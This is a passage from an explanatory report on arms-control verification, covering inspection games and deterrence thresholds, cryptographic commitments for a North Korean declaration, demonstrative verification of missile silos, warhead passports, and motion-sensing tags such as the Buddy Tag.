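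| | State complies in period 1 | State violates in period 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector visits in period 1 | −1 (the state violates in period 2) | +1 |
| Inspector waits | 0 | −1 |

If the state knows that the inspector will visit first, it waits, and if it knows that she will wait, it violates at once. She therefore has to choose at random, visiting first with some probability p. Her expected score is −p if the state complies in the first period and p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 if it violates. The state will choose whichever is worse for her, so she does best by making the two equal. Setting −p = 2p − 1 gives p = 1/3 and an expected score of −1/3. By the same reasoning, the state violates in the first period with probability 1/3. With these probabilities, the game ends in a caught violation one time in nine, an uncaught violation four times in nine, and no violation four times in nine.

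The inspector visits in the first period only a third of the time, rather than half, because an early visit leaves the second period uninspected.

### Announcing the plan

In 1966 the mathematician Michael Maschler changed Dresher's game in two ways. He treated a caught violation as bad for both sides, because the inspections had failed to prevent it. He also let the inspector announce her plan and commit to it. She publishes the odds of an inspection, then on the day uses a roulette wheel or another device that both sides trust to determine whether to inspect.

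If the inspector announces that she will visit in the first period with probability slightly above 1/3, the state does better to wait than to violate at once. It complies while an inspection remains and violates only when none is left, so she never catches a violation. If she loses half as much from a caught violation as from an uncaught one, her expected loss is 1/3 with the announcement. Without it, the state violates in the first period with probability 2/3, and her expected loss is 2/3. The state's expected gain is 1/3 in both cases.

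The announcement has to be binding, because an inspector who expects the state to comply would rather save her visit, and a state that knew she could do so would violate.

In practice, inspectors learn nothing about the periods they skip. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) shows that they can still plan well without this knowledge. In its model, the state can violate several times for different rewards, with perhaps the largest for the theft that completes enough material for a bomb. As long as the penalty for each caught violation is proportional to its reward, the inspector's best probability of inspecting in a given period depends only on how many periods and inspections are left. She can therefore follow the same plan whether or not she has already missed a violation.

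### When the inspections run out

For n periods and m inspections, with Dresher's payoffs and one possible violation, von Stengel's formula for the inspector's expected loss is

C(n − 1, m) / (C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, m))

where C(a, b) is again the number of ways to choose b things from a. Under an announced plan, this is also the probability that the inspections run out early enough for the state to violate safely. For a year of twelve monthly periods, it comes to the following.

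| Inspections allowed in the year | Chance that the state gets a safe violation |
|---|---|
| 1 | 85% |
| 2 | 70% |
| 3 | 55% |
| 4 | 42% |
| 6 | 18% |
| 8 | 4% |
| 11 | 0.02% |

Here, the inspector's remaining visits deter the state, which complicates the idea that confidence grows with each clean visit. If an inspector with three visits for twelve months uses one in January and finds nothing, she knows that the state complied that month. But she now has two visits for eleven months, and the chance of a safe violation has risen from 55 to 67 per cent. If she had not gone in January, it would have fallen to 52 per cent. In the two-period game, a clean inspection in the first period makes a violation in the second certain. Her reports cannot show whether a violation will follow, because the state complies whenever she might come and every report is therefore clean.

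When the number of inspections is fixed, the state can count the visits and plan around them. *Optimal Scheduling of Inspections* (Krieger and Avenhaus, 2018) compares two games that differ only in whether the number of inspections is fixed or merely has a fixed average. With two periods and a fixed quota of one visit, the state's expected gain is 1/3. If the inspector instead tosses a fair coin in each period, she still makes one visit on average, but the state faces an even chance of being caught whenever it violates, and its expected gain falls to zero. If the chance of inspection is slightly above one half, the state does better to comply throughout. Over twelve months, a fixed quota of six visits leaves the state an 18 per cent chance of a safe violation, while monthly coin tosses that average just over six visits leave it nothing to gain from violating. The random scheme requires the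 inspectorate to accept many visits in some years and few in others, and the state to agree to a treaty with no ceiling on visits.

### Deterrence and false alarms

Maschler's inspector succeeds by catching nobody, so deterring a violation and detecting one need separate yardsticks. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, gives the simplest for deterrence. Let d be what the state gains from an undetected violation, b what it loses if inspectors detect one, and zero the value of compliance. With detection probability P, cheating brings d(1 − P) − bP on average, so the state complies if

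P > d/(b + d)

If a government would gain as much from successful cheating as it would lose from exposure, a detection probability just over 50 per cent is enough to deter it. If the gain is nine times the loss, inspectors need more than 90 per cent, and if the loss is four times the gain, they need just over 20 per cent. Huber's 37 per cent chance of catching five warheads among the Starlink satellites would deter a government only if its loss from exposure were at least 1.7 times its gain from success.

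Avenhaus assumed that false alarms harm both sides. If the state were certain to comply, inspections could produce only false alarms, so inspectors would prefer not to inspect, and then the state would prefer to cheat. In equilibrium, the state therefore cheats some of the time. Suppose that inspectors detect 90 per cent of violations, raise a false alarm in 5 per cent of honest cases, and would accept up to ten false alarms to catch one violation they would otherwise miss. The state then cheats about once in 180 times.

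Announcement also helps when the inspector always inspects. If she declares beforehand how strong the evidence must be before she raises the alarm, she can pick a level at which compliance is an equilibrium. *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) extended this approach to a series of inspections.

*Deterrence of Arms Control Treaty Evasion by Suspect Site Inspections* (Lippitz and Strait, 1989) showed that an alarm level can be too low or too high to deter cheating. It was written at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US weapons laboratory, while American and Soviet negotiators were discussing short-notice inspections of suspect sites. In an invented example of the method, a state values successful cheating at 1, accepted compliance at 0.8, exposed cheating at 0.2 and a false accusation at 0. An inspector who accuses on the slightest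 evidence might catch every cheat but also accuse 90 per cent of honest states. Compliance is then worth 0.08 and cheating 0.2, so the state cheats. If she judges both cheats and honest states correctly 70 per cent of the time, compliance is worth 0.56 and cheating 0.44, so the state complies.

Lippitz and Strait reported a belief that the Soviet Union would do whatever it could to stop an on-site inspection from ever finding a violation. They thought inspections might still deter the Soviet Union by changing what its leaders expected to gain from evasion.

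### Catching a violation in time

The IAEA's model agreement also calls for early detection. In *Unannounced Interim Inspections*, a study for the European Commission, Avenhaus and Krieger (2010) modeled a game over the time between the start of a violation and its discovery, which the inspector tries to shorten and the state tries to lengthen. In this game, a thorough stocktaking at the end of the year finds any violation, and the inspector can add visits during the year.

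If one visit a year is certain to find any violation under way, the state's best dates to start a violation are the first day of the year and the day after the visit. A mid-year visit limits the time to discovery to six months in both cases, and the inspector loses nothing by publishing the date. With k evenly spaced visits of this kind, the limit falls to 1/(k + 1) of a year. If a single visit has only a 50% chance of finding the violation, it should come earlier, after four months, and the expected time to discovery is eight months.

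Avenhaus and Krieger applied this to a store of 100 sealed casks of spent fuel, of which the state opens one. To cut the expected detection time to just under seven months, inspectors can check 78 seals on one visit or 39 on each of two. The choice depends on what each trip costs.

This analysis assumes that the state sees the inspection happen. If it did not, as might be the case with remote monitoring, the inspector would choose the date at random, and the expected time to detection with one perfect inspection would fall from 6 months to about 4.4.

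The timing game can also include deterrence. Suppose that the state's gain grows with each undiscovered month, and that exposure brings a loss equal to 60 per cent of the gain from a whole undiscovered year. Any visit between 40 and 60 per cent of the way through the year then makes compliance the state's best choice. Avenhaus calls such a range of effective inspection plans the "cone of deterrence", a term he takes from a 1992 paper on site selection by the Canadian mathematician Marc Kilgour.

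### Choosing sites and dividing effort between states

The same idea applies to the choice of sites. Suppose the state might cheat at one of three sites. At a production hall, the gain from undetected cheating is three times the loss from exposure. At a laboratory the two are equal, and at a workshop the gain is a quarter of the loss. By Avenhaus's inequality, if inspectors miss nothing, they deter the state by visiting the hall with a probability above 75 per cent, the laboratory above 50 and the workshop above 20. These probabilities add up to 1.45 visits, so two visits are enough, and the inspectors can use the spare effort at any of the sites. But if they pick two of the three sites at random, each has a 67 per cent chance of a visit, which is below the hall's threshold, and the state will cheat there.

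Actual selection rules are often cruder. Under an arrangement between the IAEA and Euratom, the European Union's safeguards authority, inspectors choose among a country's spent-fuel stores so that each has at least a 20 per cent chance of an unannounced visit in a year. Avenhaus and Krieger calculated that this takes four visits for Germany's 16 stores, and noted that the arrangement gives no justification for the figure of 20 per cent. On its own, a 20 per cent chance of a visit would deter only a state that stood to lose more than four times what it could gain, but these stores also have seals, cameras and regular inspections. The Chemical Weapons Convention bases its random selection of plants partly on how many each country has declared. This rule has been in dispute, according to Sengupta and Hassan's *Optimal Site Selection Strategy for Inspection Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*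 (2018).

An inspectorate with a fixed budget also has to divide it between states. Kilgour and Avenhaus studied this problem in a 1994 report to Canada's foreign ministry, *The optimal distribution of IAEA inspection effort*. In *Efficient distributions of arms-control inspection effort*, Avenhaus and Kilgour (2004) found that the best division between two states depends on the shape of the detection function, which relates inspection effort to the probability of detection.

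If each additional visit adds less to the detection probability than the one before, the curve is concave and the inspectors should spread their effort. The Yongbyon example from the last section has this shape, with a detection probability of 38 per cent after 40 visits and 63 per cent after 80. If the inspectors have 80 visits for two such complexes in different states, an even split gives each state a 38 per cent risk of detection. Putting all 80 into one complex chosen at random gives each state a risk of about 32 per cent, which is half of 63.

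If each additional visit raises the chance of detection by more than the last, the detection curve is convex, and the inspectors should concentrate on one state chosen at random. This could happen where a partial check shows little, for example at a plant whose books can only be tested against a complete stocktaking. Suppose one week at such a plant gives a 10 per cent chance of detection and two weeks give 60 per cent. Splitting two weeks between two states gives each a 10 per cent risk of detection, while spending both weeks in one state chosen by lot gives each a 30 per cent risk.

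Even the better division may not deter cheating. If the gain from cheating equals the loss from being caught, deterring each state in the Yongbyon example requires a risk of detection above 50 per cent, which takes about 58 visits per state. The inspectors have only 80 visits in all, so they cannot deter both.

### What the models leave out

These thresholds require numbers for what a government would gain from a secret weapon and lose by exposure. Avenhaus and Krieger acknowledged in 2010 that practitioners had never estimated them, and chose detection time as the payoff for that reason. Their later monograph, *Inspection Games over Time* (2020), also distinguishes plans for early detection, which need only technical quantities such as detection probabilities, from plans for deterrence, which need political ones. An inspectorate that believes the gain and loss are equal will aim for a detection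 probability just over 50 per cent, which will not deter a government that values the weapon at nine times the penalty.

Officials have also objected that game theorists presume bad faith in states that have ratified a treaty. Avenhaus replied that to show that compliance is a state's best choice, one must work out what the state would get by cheating. The objection is stronger against the prediction that a state will cheat as soon as the inspection quota is used up. That prediction holds only for a state that already wants to cheat, and many governments do not.

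The best inspection plan also depends heavily on details that may look minor. Krieger counts about 64 possible models of inspection over time, which differ, for example, in whether the state can observe visits and whether there is a deadline for detection. In the timing game, whether the inspector should fix a date or draw one at random depends only on whether the state can observe visits.

Like the sampling formulas, all these games assume a known set of opportunities to cheat, so they leave out secret sites. Better inspection of the listed sites gives a state determined to cheat more reason to do it elsewhere. It can therefore raise the prior probability of cheating off the list, which was treated as fixed in calculating the floor in the last section.

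## Committing to a full declaration and revealing it in stages

A *cryptographic commitment* lets a state avoid handing over a target list on the first day, but stops it from revising the undisclosed part of its declaration as inspections proceed. The state writes the full declaration at the start, keeps it secret and publishes a short code computed from the text. When the state later discloses an entry, inspectors check it against the code, which reveals any change made since the first day.

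The idea began with *Two techniques for verifying conventional reductions*, a 1989 article in *Arms Control Today* that proposed a paper "envelope scheme" to limit how much data NATO and the Warsaw Pact would have to exchange about their tanks and aircraft. Garwin (1990), in *Verification of Limits on Conventional Forces in Europe (CFE)*, replaced the envelopes with encrypted files. Every battalion would send the other side an encrypted list of its equipment each day, and inspectors who picked a battalion at random would receive the readable text for that battalion only. The US National Academies' *Nuclear Weapons*, a chapter of a 2005 study on monitoring, applied the method to warheads, with a separate secret record for each one.

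Glaser and Philippe developed the idea for warhead inventories in 2017 and saw two uses for it. A nuclear-armed state could commit itself now to the numbers, types and locations of its warheads, and open the old records years later to show where a particular warhead had come from. Inspectors could also check a limit on warheads without tagging them. The host would open the entry for a chosen site, and the inspectors would compare it with what they found there. In September 2018, while the United States and North Korea were in talks on denuclearisation, Philippe and colleagues proposed a version for North Korea.

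### How one code can fix every entry

The code comes from a *hash function*, an algorithm that turns a text of any length into a code of fixed length, often 256 bits. The same text always gives the same code, or hash, and even the smallest change to the text gives a completely different one. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns "hello" into a code that begins 2cf24dba and "Hello" into one that begins 185f8db3. If the function is sound, nobody can work out the text from the code, so the declaration stays secret, and nobody can find two texts with the same code, so the state cannot swap one declaration for another.

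An opponent could work out a short entry, such as "warhead store", by hashing likely phrases until one matched. The state therefore adds a long random number to each entry before hashing it, and discloses the number when it opens the entry.

A *Merkle tree* lets the state open one entry of the declaration at a time, whereas hashing the whole declaration as a single text would force it to disclose all of it or nothing. With four sites, the state hashes each entry to get h1, h2, h3 and h4. It joins h1 to h2 and hashes the pair to get *a*, then does the same with h3 and h4 to get *b*. It then hashes *a* and *b* together to get the top code, which it publishes.

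To open site 4, the state discloses that site's entry and random number, along with h3 and *a*. The inspectors hash the entry with its random number to get h4, combine h4 with h3 to get *b*, and combine *a* with *b*. If the result equals the published top code, the entry was in the declaration from the start. If the state had altered one letter, the codes would not match. Because h3 and *a* are only codes, the inspectors learn nothing about the other three sites.

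### A grid over North Korea

Philippe and colleagues laid a grid over the map of North Korea, with points one minute of latitude or longitude apart, which is about 1.9 km from north to south and 1.4 km from east to west. The grid covers seven degrees of longitude and six of latitude, which makes 420 × 360 = 151,200 points. Nine binary digits are enough for each coordinate, so every point has an 18-digit binary address. Each digit determines which of two branches to take in an 18-level Merkle tree, so the address leads to a leaf that belongs to that point alone. To open a leaf, the state discloses its contents and 18 other hashes, which take up less than 600 bytes.

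North Korea would probably declare 100 to 200 sites, so more than 99.8 per cent of the leaves would be empty. These leaves also need random numbers, because otherwise they would all have the same hash, and inspectors who had seen one would recognise the others. Empty leaves help inspectors check whether the declaration is complete, because a state can prove that it did not declare a place by opening only the leaf for that place. If it had committed itself to a plain list, it would have to open the whole list. The state cannot later produce a different entry for the same place, because each place has only one leaf.

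The leaf for a real site has nested layers. The outer layer gives the facility's type, coordinates and status, and the hash of an inner layer. The inner layer gives the number of warheads and missiles and the amount and isotopic composition of any uranium and plutonium. The state can therefore reveal that a store exists long before it reveals what is inside, but it cannot alter the entry in the meantime. The outer layer also includes a random number supplied by the inspectors, which proves that the state prepared the commitment after receiving the number.

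In the proposed first stage, North Korea agrees to freeze production of weapons material and leave its weapons where they are, while satellites monitor for movement between sites. When a site is due for inspection, the state opens the outer layer but can keep the inner layer closed until shortly before the inspectors arrive. The inspectors check the hashes and count the warheads. If the entry lists six and they find seven, the state cannot substitute a corrected list, and because of the freeze it cannot claim that the seventh arrived recently.

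Without a freeze, an honest state could fail an inspection because it had moved a missile for repair, and a dishonest state could use the same excuse. For longer periods, the state could publish a new signed commitment at regular intervals, each including a hash of the previous one. If it revised an earlier declaration, the hashes would no longer match.

### Who picks the next site

Philippe and colleagues conclude that confidence in the whole declaration grows with each successful inspection. How much it grows depends on who chooses the sites. Suppose the state declares 150 sites and 15 entries are false, for example because those sites hold more warheads than declared. By the sampling formula from the probability section, inspectors who open 20 entries at random have about a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one false one. If the state chooses the order, it can leave the false entries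 until last, and inspectors will find nothing wrong in the first 135 visits.

A cheating state that chooses the order in which its sites are inspected passes the early inspections just as an honest one does, so those inspections hardly change the odds of cheating. They do rule out a state that has falsified everything, and seals on the visited sites can stop the state from using them as hiding places later. But if the odds start out even between an honest state and one with 15 false entries, the probability of cheating should still be close to 50 per cent after 20 clean visits to sites chosen by the state, compared with about 9 per cent if the sites were chosen at random.

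The 2019 paper acknowledges that random selection would give the United States more confidence, and that North Korea might prefer to start with sites that are already known or less sensitive. Even an honest state has good reason for that preference, because the random selection that helps inspectors find false entries also exposes real weapon stores. If ten of its 150 sites store weapons, 20 random openings have a 77 per cent chance of exposing at least one of them. A compromise keeps some of the benefit of random selection. If the state picks the first 15 sites and inspectors then draw five at random from the rest, they have about a 45 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 15 false entries.

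Random selection is also hard to carry out on the grid. With 150 sites among 151,200 points, a random point holds a site about 0.1 per cent of the time. The rectangle includes sea and parts of neighbouring countries, but even among the roughly 46,000 points inside North Korea, only one in 300 would hold a site. In the National Academies' simpler arrangement, the state publishes one hash for each record and the inspectors pick a hash. North Korea could publish such a list, with numbered entries, alongside the grid. The length of the list would reveal the number of sites unless the state added dummy entries, as the National Academies suggested. With 150 dummies and 150 real entries, inspectors would need to open about 40 entries for the same 90 per cent chance, but would still travel to only about 20 sites.

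A state can try to hide a site by committing to its grid point as empty, without putting a false entry on the list of sites. The table shows how many visits inspectors would need for a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one violation, assuming they recognise any violation at a place they visit.

| How the next site is chosen | 15 of the 150 declared sites have false entries | 15 secret sites are committed as empty points |
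|---|---|---|
| The state decides | Up to 136 | No number is enough |
| At random from the declared sites | About 20 | No number is enough |
| At random from all grid points in the country | About 6,500 | About 6,500 |

Inspectors would have to search about 2.6 square kilometres on each of those 6,500 visits. For secret sites, therefore, the escrow does not lower the floor described in the probability section. The National Academies made a narrower claim than the 2019 paper. They argued that random samples could show a declaration to be accurate, but treated weapons at undeclared facilities as a separate, harder problem.

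### What the commitment proves

When an entry matches the top code, inspectors know that the state wrote it before publishing the code and has not altered it since. The match does not show whether the entry was true or complete when written, because a false list produces a hash just as a true one does.

The commitment still makes lying harder. The state has to choose its false entries on the first day, before it knows which sites inspectors will visit or how much foreign intelligence agencies have found out. It also has to make those entries consistent with each other, because it cannot change one after inspectors have seen another. If the declaration includes production records, a false figure for the plutonium in one store has to agree with the declared output of the reactors and the declared stocks everywhere else. The National Academies expected parties to run such checks years later,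 when they gained access to the whole declaration.

The commitment also locks in honest mistakes. A state that miscounts its drums cannot quietly correct the entry, so it needs an agreed way to publish amendments. Any such procedure gives a dishonest state some room to revise its account, especially if it can amend an entry after inspectors have chosen it.

### Challenges at suspected sites

The grid lets inspectors follow up intelligence about a site that the state has not yet disclosed. If the United States suspects a place, it gives North Korea the coordinates, and North Korea opens the leaf for that point. If the leaf contains a site, both sides wait for an inspection at a later stage. If the leaf is empty, North Korea has committed to the claim that nothing relevant is there, and a special inspection has to settle the matter. Philippe and colleagues argue that this risk of exposure would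 make it in North Korea's interest to declare everything from the beginning.

That incentive is limited by the quality of the intelligence behind the challenges. By the deterrence inequality in the last section, a state that would gain as much from a secret site as it would lose from exposure is deterred only if the chance of exposure is above 50 per cent. That chance is the product of three others: that an intelligence agency suspects the right place, that its government challenges the site, and that the inspectors then find the violation. If these were, for illustration, 70, 80 and 80 per cent, the chance of exposure would be about 45 per cent, too low to deter that state.

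A challenge also reveals intelligence. Once the United States names the coordinates, North Korea knows that the site is under suspicion and can start removing evidence. It may also work out whether the information came from a satellite or an informant. Mixing the suspected site's coordinates with random ones would not hide the suspicion. If the Americans asked about 100 points and 99 were random, the chance that one of the random points had landed on a particular secret site would be about 0.2 per cent, so North Korea would conclude that the Americans knew about the site. Decoys would have to be places that an analyst might suspect, such as military bases. A government that wants to protect a source may decide not to make the challenge.

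A cheating state could also exploit the rule that both sides wait if the site is in the escrow. It could list the secret site as an ordinary store with no warheads. A challenge would then confirm that the site was in the declaration, and the state would have until the scheduled inspection to empty it, though satellite images might show the trucks. Inspectors could reduce this risk by asking the state to open the inner layer immediately and by visiting soon afterwards. The entry would also need to cover every relevant building near the point, since an area of 2.6 square kilometres can contain both a declared bunker and an undeclared one.

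The escrow does not give inspectors the right to enter a site. North Korea refused the IAEA a special inspection in 1993, and it could refuse again when a challenged leaf turns out to be empty. The agreement therefore has to require North Korea to accept inspections after a challenge and specify the consequences of a refusal.

### If the hash function fails or the talks do

A commitment of this kind may have to last for decades, and hash functions can become insecure over that time. The National Academies described the function SHA-1 as secure in 2005, but in 2017 researchers published two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 hash. Finding two texts with the same 256-bit hash by brute force would take about 2^128 attempts, which is not feasible, but a flaw in the function could make it much easier. A state that could find such pairs could prepare two versions of an entry and decide later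 which one to reveal.

Cryptographers had expected the failure of SHA-1 for many years before it happened. Philippe and colleagues therefore suggest that, if doubts arise about a hash function, the state can commit to the same declaration again with a stronger function. They also suggest letting each side choose a hash function and combining the two so that the result stays secure as long as either function does.

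The commitment's secrecy is less at risk than its binding force. A 256-bit top code is far too short to contain a declaration, and because of the random numbers, a vast number of different declarations would fit it. Even an opponent with unlimited computing power could not tell from the top code alone which one was real. An encrypted declaration, the other method the National Academies considered, gives the opponent the whole text in encrypted form, and he needs only the key or a weakness in the cipher to read it. With either method, he could also try to steal the state's own files.

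If the talks collapse, the United States keeps the top code and whatever North Korea has already opened. The unopened entries stay secret, so an honest North Korea has lost only the secrecy of the sites it has disclosed. If talks resume years later, the old code still commits North Korea to its original declaration. Philippe and colleagues write that handing over the code would meet the American demand for a comprehensive declaration. It would meet the demand only formally, because the secrecy that protects North Korea also keeps American officials from comparing the declaration with their intelligence or using it to plan inspections until North Korea opens entries.

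A cheating state can also use a collapse of the process to avoid exposure. If a random draw lands on a false entry, the state can start a dispute over something else and leave before opening that entry. Outsiders would find it hard to distinguish this from an honest state losing patience with the process. To deter such an exit, the parties would have to agree beforehand that sanctions stay in place until the state has opened every entry already drawn.

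### Silos chosen by a public random number

States may want to prove that they are keeping a promise when no treaty provides for inspectors. After Russia suspended New START, the US-Russian treaty on strategic weapons, in 2023, both countries promised to keep to its limits but stopped the verification activities that could have confirmed they were doing so. In *Verification Without a Treaty*, a report from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Patton and Podvig (2025) propose *demonstrative verification* for such cases. The state makes a public promise, publishes a procedure for checking it, and carries out the check so that anyone can follow it with commercial satellites and public data. In *The TPNW and nuclear disarmament verification*, Philippe and Mian (2022) described a similar approach, "active reassurance", for states that give up nuclear weapons.

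In the main example, a state with 300 missile silos promises to keep missiles in no more than 100 of them. It publishes the names and coordinates of all 300. It then makes a numbered list of 200 empty silos, adds a random number to each line, and publishes a hash of each line. Every six months, on a date fixed in advance, it shows that a randomly chosen silo on the list is empty.

The state cannot influence the choice. On the day before the demonstration, it takes a number from a public source such as the random-number service of the University of Chile, which draws on earthquake signals and data from Santiago's public transport. A fixed calculation turns this number into two line numbers, 138 and 142 in the report's example. The state reveals both lines, and anyone can check them against the published hashes. The same random number decides which of the two silos the state must show.

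The state then opens the silo. Commercial satellites can easily see an open cover, but they may not be able to tell whether there is a missile deep inside. Patton and Podvig think leaving the cover open for a long time might be enough to show that the silo is empty, since a state would be unlikely to expose a missile and its warheads to the weather. Alternatively, a crew could stream live video of the opening and paint a pattern beside the silo for satellites to photograph in the following days. The report outlines a field experiment, ideally at one of the 50 American silos that hold no missile.

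Random selection reveals much less here than it would in North Korea, because the silos' locations are already public and only their status is secret. The list is also easier to check for completeness because, according to the National Academies, satellites can readily confirm how many silos a country has. The promise does not cover mobile missiles.

Suppose the state secretly keeps 150 missiles in its silos. Only 150 silos are then empty, so if it completes its list of 200 with loaded silos, 50 lines are false. Each demonstration has a 25 per cent chance of selecting a false line, so the chance of detection reaches 90 per cent after eight demonstrations, or four years. The state could instead unload 50 missiles before each demonstration and reload them afterwards, but Patton and Podvig point out that this would take 100 operations every six months and would probably be noticed.

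The state could more easily list 50 of the empty silos twice. Every silo it had to show would then be empty. To guard against this, the state must open two lines each time, but the chance that both name the same silo is only about 0.25 per cent. This check works much better if the list stays the same. After ten years, the state would have opened up to 40 different lines, and the chance of a duplicate among them would be about 89 per cent. But the procedure allows the state to publish a new list at any time, for example after moving missiles, and finding the same silo on two different lists does not prove cheating.

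The random numbers in the report's example must be much longer. They have ten digits, and with 300 known silo names there are only three trillion combinations, so a computer with a modern graphics card could find out in minutes which silos are empty. A state might also be able to empty a silo within a day of the draw. The report argues that a state could not remove a missile after the draw, because removing the warheads and then the missile takes at least several hours each, but those figures don't rule it out. A shorter interval between the draw and the inspection, or satellite pictures of the silo during that time, would make the test more convincing.

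Patton and Podvig also suggest that states place barriers with radar reflectors in front of warhead bunkers, so that satellites could detect whether anyone had moved the barriers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections Without Inspectors* proposes a cooperative version of the same approach, in which states would expose their missiles and other delivery systems so that satellites could count them.

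### A secret record for each warhead

Warheads move more often than silos or storage sites, so a commitment to where they are soon goes out of date. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* proposes a "warhead passport", a chain of commitments that follows each warhead through its life. When a country moves, repairs or dismantles a warhead, it records the time, place, status, components and staff involved, and immediately sends the other country a commitment to that record. Each record contains a hash of the warhead's previous record, so the country cannot rewrite the warhead's history without breaking the chain. The recipient cannot tell from the commitments which ones belong to the same warhead or how many warheads there are.

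With each commitment, the owner sends a *zero-knowledge proof*, a short piece of data that shows the hidden record obeys agreed rules without disclosing the record. The rules might allow dismantling only at certain plants, or require a rail journey between two bases to take between 72 and 80 hours. If a blizzard delays the train by a day, the owner cannot produce the normal proof and has to mark the record as an exception and explain it. The other country can accept the explanation or refer the matter to a joint commission.

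At agreed intervals, each side chooses some of the other's commitments and asks for particular details, such as the location and the operation. Because the asking side chooses, the owner cannot save its false records for last. Opening one record can also reveal something about others. If Russia learns that a record concerns maintenance in Texas and sees the link to the previous record, it knows that both concern the same warhead and can often infer where it was before.

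The system uses both an American and a Russian hash function because neither country trusts the other's. It places the two hashes side by side, so a state would have to defeat both functions to swap a record. This does not protect secrecy in the same way, because if one function leaked its input, the other would not prevent the leak. In tests, the proof for each record took about half an hour to produce and less than a tenth of a second to check. The developers showed a prototype to the US State Department in 2023.

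The proofs test whether the records follow the rules and agree with each other, but not whether they match the warheads. For that, the system relies on the inventory databases that the United States and Russia already keep. The paper argues that both have strong reasons to keep these accurate, because false entries could lead them to lose track of a weapon and foreign intelligence might notice the discrepancies. This is a good argument against false records for warheads in the system, but a state could keep other warheads out of it and track them accurately in a separate database. No proof would fail, because no record of those warheads would reach the other side. The paper presents the system as a complement to on-site inspections and other monitoring. An inspector who found a warhead without a passport would have clear evidence of a violation, but would first need a reason to look there.

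## Counting declared weapons: tags, field trials and the New START record

The warhead passport is an electronic version of an older idea, a physical tag for each permitted weapon. Steven Fetter and Thomas Garwin's *Using Tags to Monitor Numerical Limits in Arms Control Agreements* (1989) describes what tags could do for a treaty that limits weapons without banning them. Such a limit is hard to verify because any weapon an inspector sees may be a permitted one, whereas under a complete ban one sighting is evidence of a violation.

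### One tag for each permitted weapon

Suppose the limit is 100 missiles, and inspectors count 30 at one base in January, 40 at a second in June and 50 at a third in December. The counts add up to 120, but the state may have moved some missiles between visits, so nobody can tell whether it ever had more than 100 at once. Inspecting every base on the same day would settle the question, but it would take many inspectors and show a potential attacker where all the missiles were.

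Under Fetter and Garwin's scheme, the inspecting side makes exactly 100 tags and the state attaches one to each missile. This "transforms a numerical limit into a ban on untagged items", because any missile without a valid tag is illegal wherever inspectors find it. The state gains nothing by holding tags back, since each one it keeps leaves a missile untagged.

The scheme fails if the state can copy a tag or move it from one weapon to another. Glitter blown into a layer of epoxy makes a good tag because nobody can reproduce the random pattern. The tag also has to go on a part that the state cannot easily swap. If inspectors tagged a tank's fender, the state could unbolt it and move it from tank to tank, so the turret is a better place for the tag. The state might also fear that a tag contained a camera or a homing device. Fetter and Garwin suggested supplying twice as many tags as necessary,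 so that the state could pick half at random and take them apart.

To show how few inspections tags might require, they imagined 100 untagged mobile missiles hidden in a legal deployment area. Each inspection covers 1 per cent of the area and has a 20 per cent chance of finding each missile in that part, so its chance of finding a given illegal missile is 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.2 per cent. If the 100 missiles are scattered independently, the chance that all of them escape one inspection is 0.998 to the hundredth power, or 82 per cent. At four inspections a year, the chance that they all escape for two years is 20 per cent. The chance of finding at least one is therefore about 80 per cent, however many legal missiles share the area.

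As with the sampling formula in the probability section, the result depends on the number of violations. The same eight inspections have a 27 per cent chance of finding at least one illegal missile if there are 20, and a 15 per cent chance if there are ten. The result also assumes that the missiles are scattered. If the state parked all 100 in one spot, eight inspections would have only about an 8 per cent chance of reaching it, though inspectors who did would almost certainly find some of them.

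Fetter and Garwin doubted that inspectors would often find an untagged missile, because the host controls access. A cheating state would invent a reason to delay or refuse an inspection rather than let inspectors see the missile. The inspecting government would then have to act on the refusal. Fetter and Garwin worried that once a tagging system existed, the world might accept only an untagged missile as proof of cheating.

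### The Buddy Tag

Armed forces may not want a foreign device attached to a nuclear weapon, because it might affect the weapon's safety or help an enemy target it. A tag with a serial number would also let inspectors follow one weapon from base to base. In the early 1990s, engineers at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States proposed the Buddy Tag, which stays near the weapon without touching it. *Buddy Tag's Motion Sensing and Analysis Subsystem* (Jordan, 1991) describes the device, which the team expected to be about the size of a briefcase.

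The state receives one tag for each permitted weapon and keeps it at the same site as the weapon. When the other side announces an inspection of that site, the state must stop moving weapons and tags in or out. From that moment, a motion sensor in each tag records any movement. On arrival, the inspectors check that the tags are genuine, that nobody has tampered with them and that they have not moved. They then check that there are as many tags as weapons.

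Glaser, DeLand and colleagues (2016), in *A Fresh Look at the Buddy-Tag Concept*, gave the example of a state that declares 50 warheads at two sites but has 60. It has only 50 tags, so at least one site must have fewer tags than warheads. If the inspectors pick that site, the state cannot bring in tags from the other one without setting off the tags' sensors.

The state can, however, choose which site is short of tags. It could keep 30 warheads at each of two sites, with 30 tags at the first and 20 at the second. One random inspection would then catch the shortage only half the time. If the state had ten sites and left only one short, the chance would be 10 per cent per inspection, though repeated inspections would raise it.

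### What the tag trials tested

Jordan reported the first trials, which tested the motion sensor. It had to detect very gentle movement without raising false alarms, since an alarm would amount to accusing a state of breaking a treaty. The team set it up 1.2 metres from a 27-tonne lorry driving over a speed bump, and 3.7 metres from a railway track as a locomotive passed at 72 km/h. They also recorded aircraft and helicopters overhead. After filtering, an acceleration of ten millionths of gravity stood out clearly from the noise.

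Jordan thought no state could move a tag gently enough to stay below the acceleration threshold. In principle, a tag that accelerated smoothly at just under the threshold, then slowed at the same rate, could travel ten kilometres in less than six hours, but no lorry on a road moves nearly that smoothly.

Sandia and Princeton University revived the idea for warheads in 2015, with money from the US State Department. *Minimally Intrusive Verification of Deep Nuclear Warhead Reductions* (DeLand, Glaser and colleagues, 2017) describes a prototype made from a small commercial computer, a sensor that measures acceleration and rotation, and batteries that last just over 24 hours. The tag shows a green light if it has stayed still for the required period and a red light if it has moved. It had to raise an alarm if moved more than one metre, but not if moved less than 75 centimetres. The team called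 these distances arbitrary because it had not studied the sites where a state might use the tag.

Three specialists, including Jordan, reviewed the design. One warned that a cheat might move the tag a little, rotate it and move it again in the same direction, so that the movements seemed to cancel out. The software therefore has to check rotation as well as straight-line motion. A reviewer also asked whether a cheap satellite-navigation receiver would work. It would be accurate only to a few metres, but the nearest other site is usually kilometres away.

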